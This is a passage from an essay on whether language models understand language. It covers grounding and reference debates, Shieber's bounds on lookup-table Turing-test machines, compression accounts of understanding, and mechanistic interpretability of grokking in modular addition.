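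This works only if the distances between words mirror the distances between things, and to some extent they do. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), researchers can map the word representations of language models onto those of vision models and then retrieve the right visual concepts. A text-only model still needs someone to supply the visual representations and connect them to its own, as the octopus needed the objects to sink. But it seems to have learned much of what it needs to identify a coconut before seeing one.

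### Patterns without an interpretation

Looking inside a model would not answer these critics. On Searle's view, a probe finds only another formal pattern. To the objection that a network's internal representations are themselves meanings, Bender and Koller replied that these representations capture similarities between words but have no interpretation linking them to anything else. Intervening on the representations does not change this. Replacing Texas features with California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that the model used those features, but a person working through the same arithmetic on paper could make the same replacement and get the same result without learning that it had anything to do with Texas.

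Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a similar point about logic. A component that outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, computes "and" if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the same component computes "or", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. The numbers could also stand for high and low voltage, and the pattern of inputs and outputs gives no reason to prefer one reading over another.

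Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument has two premises. The first is that words need a speaker's intentions to have a meaning on a particular occasion. For example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she said something false, although everyone present would naturally take her words in the sense that makes them true. Her intention therefore helps determine what she said. The second premise is that language models have no such intentions, not even unconscious ones. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing, and that we learn from them by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them.

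One of their reasons for the second premise is wrong. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector (list of numbers) whether the word refers to the animal or to the sports equipment. This is true of the vector that enters the first layer, but attention heads then add information from the surrounding words, so the later vectors for "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This evidence from inside the model counts against that part of their case, but it does not answer their further claim that any set of vectors, however well it separates the two meanings, is open to infinitely many interpretations.

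### Where the meaning could come from

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that words can have meaning without being connected to things. We understand "perpetual motion machine", although it refers to nothing. We also know what a postage stamp is, although stamps could be made of glass, or be scents exchanged by intelligent ants. In every case, someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, and reference is one optional part of its role. Text can teach these relations because people with concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill therefore hold that we can determine meaning in a model only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, which is a mechanistic criterion.

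Searle would reply that his rules could contain all those relations, with "stamp", "letter" and "pay" replaced by squiggles. Connecting the words to pictures would not satisfy him either. Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, argues that a model's map of related words gives it semantics and that a camera connects the map to real apples. But Searle already considered adding a camera, in the case of the robot, and Wright does not explain why it should count for more in a language model.

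Another reply is that models inherit reference from people. Millière and Buckner point out that, on the prevailing view among philosophers of language, we often refer through other speakers to things we have never encountered. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. Suppose Lucy's only information about the mathematician Peano is a false sentence on a website. When she repeats it, she still says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. A model also gets its words from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with the philosopher Saul Kripke's condition that a person who learns a name must intend to use it as the people they got it from did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think a very slight intention would be enough, but admit they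 have no clear argument that models have one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look to a model's training history instead. They distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that the central one is *referential* grounding, the connection between an internal state and what it is about. They draw on theories that explain this connection partly by function. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping is their function, and a heart that stops pumping is failing at it whether or not anyone is watching. If training preserved an internal state because it kept track of some fact, then keeping track of that fact is the state's function, and the state can misrepresent it.

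Predicting the next token may give a model's states only functions that concern text. Training on human feedback can add functions that concern the world, because people rate answers partly on whether they are true. Raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia because Canberra is the capital, and training strengthens whatever inside the model produced the better answer. A model's training history could also settle whether our component computes "and" or "or", because only one reading would explain why training kept it. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that models need neither a body nor a camera to acquire functions that concern the world.

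Raters reward what they believe and like, as well as what is true, so some of a model's states may have the function of pleasing raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to reference, and say that having grounded states is probably not enough for understanding.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions. The positions differ on whether models grasp how pieces of text relate to one another, whether the models' words refer to things, and what makes them refer.

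| Position | Relations between texts | Reference to things | Source of the reference | Defended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | None | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Relations only | Yes | No | None | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Inner map | Yes | Yes | The model's inner structure resembles the world's | Søgaard in earlier work |
| Inherited words | Yes | Yes | The words come from people who used them to refer | Mandelkern and Linzen |
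| Chatbots only | Yes | Only in chatbots | Training on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

Søgaard doubts that anyone can seriously hold the first position, because models draw correct inferences about text they have never seen and are too small to have memorised most of their training data. He argues against relying on inherited words alone, because a model that had learned only to put a capital letter after a full stop would then count as referring to things. He proposes combining the inner map with inheritance, so that colour words may get their reference mainly from the map and proper names mainly from other speakers. In his account, the map provides reference by matching another representation of the world, such as a vision model's. Searle would call this matching one set of symbols to another.

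Søgaard objects to the chatbots-only position by imagining a model already so good that training on feedback changes none of its weights. The position implies that only the trained copy's words would refer to anything, even though the copy is identical to the original. He finds this absurd. Defenders can reply that history often matters in this way. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money. But if history matters, nobody could discover whether a model's words refer to things by examining its activations alone.

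### Answering Searle

Searle allowed the program in the room to be as good as anyone likes, so a defender of a mechanistic criterion cannot answer him by finding a more impressive circuit. The defender needs a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another, and selection by training is one candidate. Searle would object that the man in the room could carry out the steps of a model with that history and still learn no Chinese. The defender therefore also has to defend the systems reply, arguing that the understanding belongs to the system whose states have that history and not to whoever carries out its steps. Since a state can be about something in a system that understands nothing, the defender also has to explain what else understanding requires. If it requires grasping connections, evidence about circuits becomes relevant, because it can show whether one state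 leads to another, as with Dallas and Texas.

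## How large the table would be: from compression to inner structure

Whether one internal state leads to another is a fact about a system's workings, but an observer can sometimes learn about those workings without opening the system. Suppose a device has room for 1,000 stored answers, and someone asks it to add pairs of numbers below 1,000, of which there are a million. If it gets a hundred randomly chosen pairs right, it must be working out the sums somehow rather than reading them off a list, because its list would cover only one pair in a thousand.

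Block's table would pass any such test because it has an entry for everything a judge could type. This makes it enormous, and the computer scientist Stuart Shieber has calculated how long a test could be before the table would no longer fit in the universe.

### The longest test a table could pass

The table has to grow with every word the judge might say. English carries about five bits of information per word, so on average a listener is as uncertain about the next word as about a choice between 32 equally likely ones. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a judge produces 16.7 bits a second. A table for one second of talk needs about 100,000 entries, and a table for two seconds needs ten billion.

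In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), the longest test that such a machine can pass is

t = log₂(αr³) / (kβ)

Here t is the time in seconds, and r is the radius of a spherical store in light-seconds (a light-second is about 300,000 kilometres). α is the number of bits that fit into a sphere with a radius of one light-second, so the whole store holds αr³ bits. β is the judge's rate of 16.7 bits a second, and k is the number of one-way trips that signals must make between the judge and the edge of the store, which we can set to 1 for now. The formula follows from giving each entry a single bit, the least it could take up. A table for t seconds then needs 2^(βt) bits, and the longest possible test is the one whose table just fills the store.

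Shieber allowed one bit per Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres across. Storing anything at a smaller scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. He set α to 4.8 × 10¹³¹ and the store's radius to that of the universe, which he estimated from its age as 2.2 × 10¹⁷ light-seconds. This gives a capacity of about 4.9 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 610, and dividing by 16.7 gives 36.6 seconds. His α is about 18 times too high because of an error in converting metres to Planck lengths, but correcting it shortens the test by only a quarter of a second. Doubling the store adds only one bit to the conversation, so even a universe ten times older would allow only 37.2 seconds.

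A store of this size would also be useless, since a signal from its edge would take almost seven billion years to arrive. If replies have to arrive before the test ends, no part of the store can be more than t light-seconds away. Putting r = 36.5 into the formula gives 27.2 seconds, and putting in 27.2 gives 27.1, after which the answer stops changing. The result no longer depends on the age of the universe. If a signal has to travel out and back, k is 2 and the formula gives 13.5 seconds for each trip, so the whole test lasts 26.9 seconds.

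Shieber repeated the calculation for other stores. I have converted his times into words at 200 words a minute.

| Store | Longest test | Words from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 seconds | 122 |
| As large as signal time allows | 27.1 seconds | 90 |
| The same, if capacity grows with surface area instead of volume | 18.1 seconds | 60 |
| Size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds | 84 |
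| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds | 77 |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds | 19 |

The third row uses a limit from work in quantum gravity, which bounds the information in a region by its surface area. The word counts are a better guide than the times, because a judge who types slowly might take several minutes to write ninety words. A short typed chat could therefore stay within the limit for a store millions of kilometres across. A table that fit in the store in the last row would cover only a sentence or two.

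### What a pass would prove

Any real test covers only a few conversations, and a system might pass those by luck. To reason from a few conversations to all the others, Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, borrowed the interactive proof from computer science. A checker puts random questions to a prover who claims to know something, and each right answer makes it less likely that the prover is bluffing. In one of Shieber's examples, the prover claims that two huge networks of dots and lines have different structures. The checker secretly picks one, shuffles its dots and asks which network it came from. If the two have the same structure, the shuffled copy matches both and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

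Shieber treated conversations in the same way. Say a system has the capacity to converse if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and passes if it does so in at least three-quarters of n conversations chosen at random. The chance that a system without the capacity passes is less than e^(−n/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

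A system that passes can therefore almost certainly handle half of all possible conversations, and storing half of them takes nearly as much room as storing them all. In 2007 Shieber assumed that the universe holds no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, which limits a memorising machine to conversations of about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. If the capacity were a thousand orders of magnitude larger, the limit would still be only 800 words. So if a system no larger than the universe passes enough tests of more than a minute, we can infer from its behaviour that it almost certainly does not work by memorising replies.

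This works only if the judge picks the questions unpredictably and keeps them secret. If they leak, a machine needs to store only those answers. Shieber compared this to a "cooked demo", which can impress onlookers but not the person who arranged it. Published benchmarks have the same weakness, as GPT-4's poor results on unfamiliar programming problems illustrated. Judges also don't choose at random from all possible conversations, so a pass is mainly evidence about the kinds of conversation people have.

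### Whether this answers Block

In 2007 Shieber agreed with Block that the memorising machine is conceivable, and that passing the test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. In the later paper he concluded that the machine is no longer a valid objection to the test. That is right if we want to know whether to trust a pass, but it doesn't affect Block's answer to the constitutive question, which needs only a conceivable machine that talks sensibly without thinking. Block could also give Shieber the reply he gave Dennett, that a limit on what a system stores is a condition on its internals.

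Ruling out the table does not rule out other machines that Block distrusted. His computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body needs a lot of storage, but the amount does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber said that he had answered only Block's argument and that another argument might succeed.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, denied that the table has to be unintelligent. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he first considered who could have filled it in. Even after limiting the judge to messages of 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, he counted about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. Fifty exchanges give a tree with more than 10^17,500 branching points. If actors wrote all the replies, he argued, the machine would only be relaying their thoughts after a delay.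 A machine that relays an actor's live answers is plainly not thinking. The same is true if the actors prepare replies one or two messages ahead, and no particular delay turns the machine into a contestant in its own right.

He then supposed that someone had written a program that accurately models the mind of Aunt Bertha, the woman whose replies Block's machine imitates. Software tools called compilers routinely rewrite programs to run faster, for instance by replacing a repeated step with a separate instruction for each case. Take a program that receives two numbers, each 0 or 1, and keeps a running total. A compiler could turn it into four rules:

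- if the numbers are 0 and 0, answer 0
- if they are 0 and 1, answer 1
- if they are 1 and 0, answer 1
- if they are 1 and 1, answer 2

McDermott proved that similar rewriting could turn the Aunt Bertha program into Block's table, because an hour allows only finitely many messages. Each step leaves the behaviour unchanged, and he saw no plausible point at which the program would stop being intelligent. Anyone who thinks the original program has a mind should therefore think the table has one too.

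The argument is weaker than it looks because steps that make no difference individually can make one together, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. The rewriting also changes when the computing happens. In the small example, the original program adds when the numbers arrive, whereas the four rules contain no addition because the compiler did it all beforehand. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) similarly describes a huge lookup table as a program that has packed the real computation into its code and only has to find the right entry. Good answers are thus evidence that something computed them at some point, unless the table arose by accident. Shieber's limit on storage lets us conclude further that the system itself computes them when the question arrives.

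### Growth instead of physics

Shieber's limit depends on the physics of our universe, but a related argument uses only the rate at which the table grows. Each extra word from the judge multiplies the table's size by about 32, so the table grows exponentially. An efficient program's time and memory might grow only with the square of the conversation's length, so doubling the length would quadruple them. Computer scientists call this slower kind of growth polynomial.

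Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the difference matters to philosophy. A table could in principle pass any test of fixed length, so someone who says that no computer could ever pass must mean that no program of reasonable size and speed could. The same distinction gives a principled reason to deny that the table thinks while allowing that a compact program with the same replies does. But growth rates describe what happens as conversations get longer without end, so they don't determine how large a program may be if it only has to talk for an hour.

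Aaronson later added a point from the mathematician Gil Kalai, that an efficient program for passing the test might exist but be too hard to find. For language models, the question is whether training can find one. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorted well-known arguments against the models and found that many come down to the claim that they can't learn human-level language from a feasible amount of text. On that view, a program that converses well could be small enough to build, but training would not produce it.

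### What a language model compresses

The size argument applies easily to language models, because we know how large they are. Meta trained the smaller of its first two Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is about 60 terabytes of text. The model's 8 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes, nearly 4,000 times less. Such a model can reproduce some passages word for word, but it cannot contain most of its training text.

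Learning to predict text is also a way of compressing it. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender only needs to transmit enough to correct the model's predictions. A token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit if p was 1/2 and ten bits if it was 1/1,024. Training raises the probability of the actual next token, which shortens the message.

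Compression alone is a poor sign of understanding, since an ordinary file archiver compresses text too. It replaces a repeated phrase with a pointer to an earlier copy, and nobody thinks it understands the phrase. An archiver can only restore the files it was given, whereas a language model also answers new questions. But a program that only counts which words follow which can also predict new text, and so compress it.

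These systems differ in the range of questions they can answer. Guerzhoy points out that a model that looks back over a fixed number of words cannot add two arbitrary integers, because with long enough numbers the digits it needs lie too far back. A system that adds long numbers reliably must therefore use some other method, but we cannot tell which one from its answers. The method taught in schools and the two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku both give 95 for 36 + 59, and both are far shorter than a list of sums. A system can also combine storing answers with computing them, or change from one to the other during training, as researchers have seen a small network do.

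### Fixed size and unlimited answers

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) turns the contrast between lists and rules into a measure. Choi defines a system's intelligence density as log₂ N / C, where C is the length of its full description in bits and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce, meaning outputs that don't help predict one another. A system *memorises* if its description has to grow with its outputs, and it *knows* a subject if its description stays the same while its outputs increase without limit.

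For multiplication, the number N of pairs of n-digit numbers is about 10²ⁿ, so log₂ N is about 6.6n. A list of the products needs one entry per pair, and each entry takes about 6.6n bits. Choi estimates that the school method, including the table of one-digit products, needs 800 bits whatever the length of the numbers.

| Digits in each number | Density of a list | Density of the school method |
|---|---|---|
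| 1 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.083 |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.83 |

The list is slightly better for one-digit numbers. For longer numbers, its density falls sharply, while the density of the school method keeps rising. Choi groups language models with the school method because their weights stay fixed however much text they produce.

This verdict is too easy to reach, because the measure does not take into account whether the outputs are correct. A model that produced endless varied nonsense would also have a fixed description and unlimited outputs, and Choi concedes that a source of pure randomness technically meets the condition. He treats correctness as a separate question, relative to a subject. To judge correctness, we have to test the model, and we can only test it on finitely many questions.

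"Without limit" is always an extrapolation, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time and a person can do only so many sums in a lifetime. Choi holds that an electronic circuit for adding numbers of a fixed length computes sums without knowing addition, since longer numbers would need a larger circuit. A written rule for adding numbers of any length does count as knowing, though the two behave identically on every number that fits into the circuit. Choi calls the infinite limit an idealisation. In practice, he suggests choosing a problem too large for memorised answers to cover and checking whether each step follows from the last by a short, regular rule. He leaves understanding to future work and links it to the ability to acquire or change such rules, so his measure would not settle whether a model that knows arithmetic understands it.

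The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defines understanding through compression in *Understanding as compression* (2019). Roughly, one person understands a thing better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. The formula for falling objects fits this well, since one line gives the distance fallen at times that no list of measurements includes. Dennett also uses compression, but to decide when a pattern in behaviour is real. If Wilkenfeld is right, evidence that a system compresses a subject is direct evidence that the system at least partly understands it.

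But shortness can't be all that matters. Someone who knows the multiplication table by heart carries more information than someone who works out each product by repeated addition, but does not understand multiplication any less. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet a beginner who has just learned them can't find that move, because working through all the possible games would take too long. Wilkenfeld can reply that the beginner can't generate the useful information, but then speed matters as well as length, as it does for Aaronson.

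Applying Wilkenfeld's account to a language model requires knowing how long its representation of a particular subject is. The size of the whole model is not enough to work this out, because the model uses the same 16 gigabytes for arithmetic, French and law. Its answers to sums show that the part it uses for arithmetic is much shorter than a list of all the sums it can do, but finding out how much shorter, and what that part consists of, requires examining the weights and activations.

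## Listing answers or deriving them: Evans's hundred sentences and a network that adds

A table of every possible conversation would not fit into the universe, but a table of answers for a small enough subject fits on a sheet of paper. If a subject contains only a hundred questions, one person can memorise the answers and another can work them out from a few principles. Both will give the same hundred answers, so their answers alone cannot show which method each person used.

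### A language with a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans described a miniature language in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). It has ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, which makes a hundred sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Ga" that John is happy and "Fb" that Harry is bald.

One speaker might know the language as a list of a hundred sentences and their meanings. Another might know twenty-one principles: whom each name stands for, what each predicate means, and a rule that a sentence is true if the person named has the property. Both speakers give the same meaning for every sentence. W. V. Quine had asked how we can say which rules a speaker follows when several sets of rules fit everything the speaker says and the speaker can't state any of them.

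Evans proposed looking at how speakers gain and lose the ability. Suppose a teacher explains the ten sentences that contain "a" and the ten that contain "F", nineteen in all because "Fa" is in both groups. A learner who compares them can work out what each word contributes and understand the other eighty-one without being taught them. A learner who only adds entries to a list has to be taught those too. If an injury then destroys what the first learner knows about "a", that learner loses the ten sentences containing it and keeps the other ninety, whereas the second learner may lose any combination of sentences.

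Martin Davies, who developed Evans's idea, added revision to learning and loss. When a speaker with the twenty-one principles discovers that "F" means tall, they reinterpret all ten sentences containing it at once. Revision can also distinguish speakers with twenty-one principles from those with twenty. The shorter set has no general rule for combining words, because each predicate's principle includes its own, such as "F followed by a name is true if that person is bald". If speakers learn that joining a predicate to a name describes how the person was yesterday, those with twenty-one principles have to correct one, while those with twenty have to correct ten.

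Evans still relied on behaviour, but he treated it as evidence of its underlying causes. As Wright (1986) explains the view, speakers have dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and a good theory has to reflect the causal structure of the states, presumably in the brain, that make up those dispositions. The behavioural evidence can mislead. A list filed by name would also lose ten sentences at once if the page about John went missing. Block's table would even pass the teaching test, because in some of its stored conversations the judge teaches a new word and then asks about it. The teaching test can therefore detect a list of sentences, but not a list that also covers the lessons.

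### One cause for many answers

Davies turned Evans's idea into a definition in 1990. Where a group of questions and answers shares a pattern, a single mechanism in the system must be responsible for the whole group. In Evans's hundred-sentence language, one component would have to contribute to all ten sentences about John. Davies called this causal systematicity and made it the main condition for *tacit knowledge* of a rule, which is knowledge that guides what someone does even if they can't state it. The criterion is mechanistic because two speakers who agree on every sentence can differ in whether they meet it.

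Davies further required that the inputs and outputs mean something, and that inputs that belong together share a physical property that triggers their common mechanism. He thought neural networks failed the second condition. A network's activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ from those in "a cup of coffee", and without a shared property he saw no reason to expect a shared mechanism.

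Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replies that similar activations are enough. Language models represent words with related meanings as nearby vectors, and nearby inputs tend to be processed similarly. Budding may be conceding too much, because a repeated word, like "bat" in the earlier example, enters the first layer as the same vector each time. That vector is a shared property, so similarity is needed only for paraphrases.

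As evidence of common mechanisms, Budding cites experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on early models such as GPT-J. They damaged a model's activations until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restored the activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. When they changed the weights of one such MLP so that the model answered "Rome", its answers to differently worded questions about the tower mostly changed too, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. If the model had stored a separate entry for each wording, the edit would not have changed its answers to the paraphrases.

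Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread and others spread too far. Peter Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well, so the first step may not show where a model stores a fact. The experiment also tests only different wordings of one fact, so a list of facts with a good system for recognising paraphrases would pass it. Evans's twenty-one principles do more, because they yield the meanings of sentences that the speaker has never met.

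There is also a dispute about the word "knowledge". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* raises it by comparing a speaker to a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit principles that the cyclist need not know. Budding sets this dispute aside and uses tacit knowledge as a way of explaining what a model does.

### A network that learns late

For one small task, researchers have found the rule itself inside a network. The task is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. With a *modulus* of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and you subtract 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

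Such tasks became popular after Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) published *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on part of a table of results and tested them on the rest. An arbitrary symbol stood for each number, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In one run, on division with a modulus of 97, a network was trained on half the table. It answered those questions almost perfectly within a thousand training steps, but had very little success on the others until about 100,000 steps. By about a million steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly.

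Power and colleagues named this delayed success *grokking*, after a word for deep understanding in Robert Heinlein's fiction. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. Grokking did not occur on the operation x³ + xy² + y, where the networks memorised their examples but did not learn to fill in the rest of the table within the allotted time, even when trained on 95 per cent of it.

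Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a network that showed grokking. They trained a single-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113, or about 3,830 pairs. The network soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the remaining 8,900 or so stayed low at first, then rose to nearly 100 per cent after around 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

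### Adding by turning

The network adds by rotation, as if turning a pointer on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. To add b to a, the pointer turns a marks from zero and then b more. Sums of 113 or more wrap around automatically, so 150 marks bring the pointer to the same place as 37.

A network has no pointer, but it can describe an angle by two numbers, the cosine and the sine. It stores these for a and for b, and then has to find the cosine and sine of the combined angle. Two formulas from school trigonometry do this with nothing but products and sums:

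cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which it computes by multiplying the two results by cos(wc) and sin(wc) respectively and adding the products. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

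With a modulus of 7, we can do this by hand. Take 5 + 4, which is 9 and so wraps around to 2. Neighbouring numbers are 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees apart, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. The formulas then give

cosine: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222

sine: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

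Apart from rounding, these are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle that belongs to 2.

The answer 2 scores 1 and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.62, so the right answer has only a narrow lead. The network widens the lead by using several dials. On a dial with *frequency* 2, each unit moves the pointer two marks instead of one, and with frequency 3 it moves the pointer three. The right answer gets the top score on every dial, while each wrong answer scores badly on at least one.

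| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The large network needs this more, because its numbers lie closer together. It used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one, but at frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990.

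### How the researchers checked

Nanda and colleagues first found the pattern in the weights. The part of the network that turns each number into a vector could have used any of 56 frequencies, but it used only six to a noticeable degree, and later parts used five of those. The researchers then measured the activations along the ten directions that the account predicted, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. At frequency 14, for example, the cosine direction carried 44.6 times the product of the cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the sines. The trigonometric formula requires these two multipliers to be equal, and they nearly are.

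The researchers also used *ablation*, which removes part of a network's activity to see what stops working. They measured the effect by the *loss*, the error score that training tries to reduce. A perfect network has a loss of 0, and one that guesses evenly among 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7. The intact network's was 0.00000024. When the researchers kept only the ten directions in the neurons' activity, the loss halved. When they removed those directions and kept the rest, it rose to 5.27, worse than guessing. The network's accuracy therefore depended on the algorithm, and the remaining activity was slightly harmful noise. The account is less complete for individual neurons, since 79 of the 512 did not fit the predicted pattern well.

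Knowing the algorithm, they could track its development through training. At each stage, they calculated the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. These *progress measures* showed three phases. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and barely used the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the algorithm and came to rely on it for the training pairs, but its answers to new pairs remained poor. Its score on new pairs rose sharply only over the next few thousand passes, as the memorised material disappeared.

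At pass 8,000, for instance, anyone judging the network by its answers would have concluded that it had only memorised its examples. Much of the rule was already in place, but the memorised answers still dominated the output. Behaviour can therefore make a system look worse than its inner workings warrant, while Block's table illustrates how it can also make one look better.

The main cause of the change was *weight decay*, a common addition to training that keeps shrinking the weights unless keeping them large improves the answers. The rule needs less total weight than the memorised answers do, so once it works well, weight decay pushes the network towards it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly describes two competing families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, Nanda's networks never grokked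 this task.

### Measuring the change

If a network replaces a list with a rule, its description should get shorter. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. The raw weights are a poor guide because much of their content is random noise left over from the start of training. The researchers therefore rounded and simplified the weights as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program, and used the file size as their measure of the network's complexity.

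Complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to answer new questions correctly. In networks trained without weight decay or similar pressure, it stayed high and they never answered new questions correctly. File size gives only an upper limit on complexity, since a better method might compress the network further. The measurement also depends on the method, as compressing the raw weights showed almost no change and rounding alone missed the rise and fall in some networks. But DeMoss and colleagues found the same rise and fall at every tolerance they tried, for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Their results agree with what Nanda's team found by tracing the algorithm, although we cannot learn what the shorter procedure is from file size alone.

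Networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same procedure. Nanda's other four networks differed from the main one only in their random starting points, but each learned a different set of three or four frequencies. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) calls the rotation method the "clock" algorithm and describes a known alternative, "pizza", which can run alongside it in the same network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can change which circuits a network learns.

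*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric method in an image-generating model that had to answer such sums with a picture. A network also need not spend a long time memorising before it generalises. With enough training data, Nanda's networks improved on training pairs and new pairs at the same time, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) explores designs meant to skip the memorising phase by leaving a network less freedom to memorise.

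These networks don't show that large language models learn most things by grokking. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced the effect with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but it was weaker and appeared only in an unusual training set-up. Nanda's team also warned that larger models use more and bigger circuits on much harder tasks, and that the team's analysis took a lot of manual work. Evidence about language models has to come from studying language models, as with the two parallel paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59.

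### The network and its table

A table can list the finished network's answer to each of the 12,769 questions, mistakes included, so no question about sums could distinguish the table from the network. The size argument doesn't help here, because by my count from the published dimensions the network has about 226,000 weights, enough to store the whole table many times over.

The network and the table differ in the way Evans pointed to. The network reached correct answers for thousands of pairs it had never seen, while someone had to fill in every row of the table. Deleting a row removes one answer, but removing a single frequency from the network damages its answers generally. A defender of the behavioural criterion can say that these differences are behavioural too, since they concern what the system would do if someone taught it or damaged it. This reply works for teaching, because a lesson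 is an input like any other, but it is weaker for damage. To remove frequency 14, a researcher has to intervene inside the network and know what to look for, and the result is informative because it bears on how the network produces its answers.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a doctor who consults an AI model about an unusual patient can't rely on its past successes, because she needs to know whether the process behind them will work on a new case. This common reason for caring about a model's inner workings doesn't apply to modular addition, which has no new cases once someone has checked all 12,769. The table is then as trustworthy as the network, and whether only the network understands is purely a question about what understanding is.

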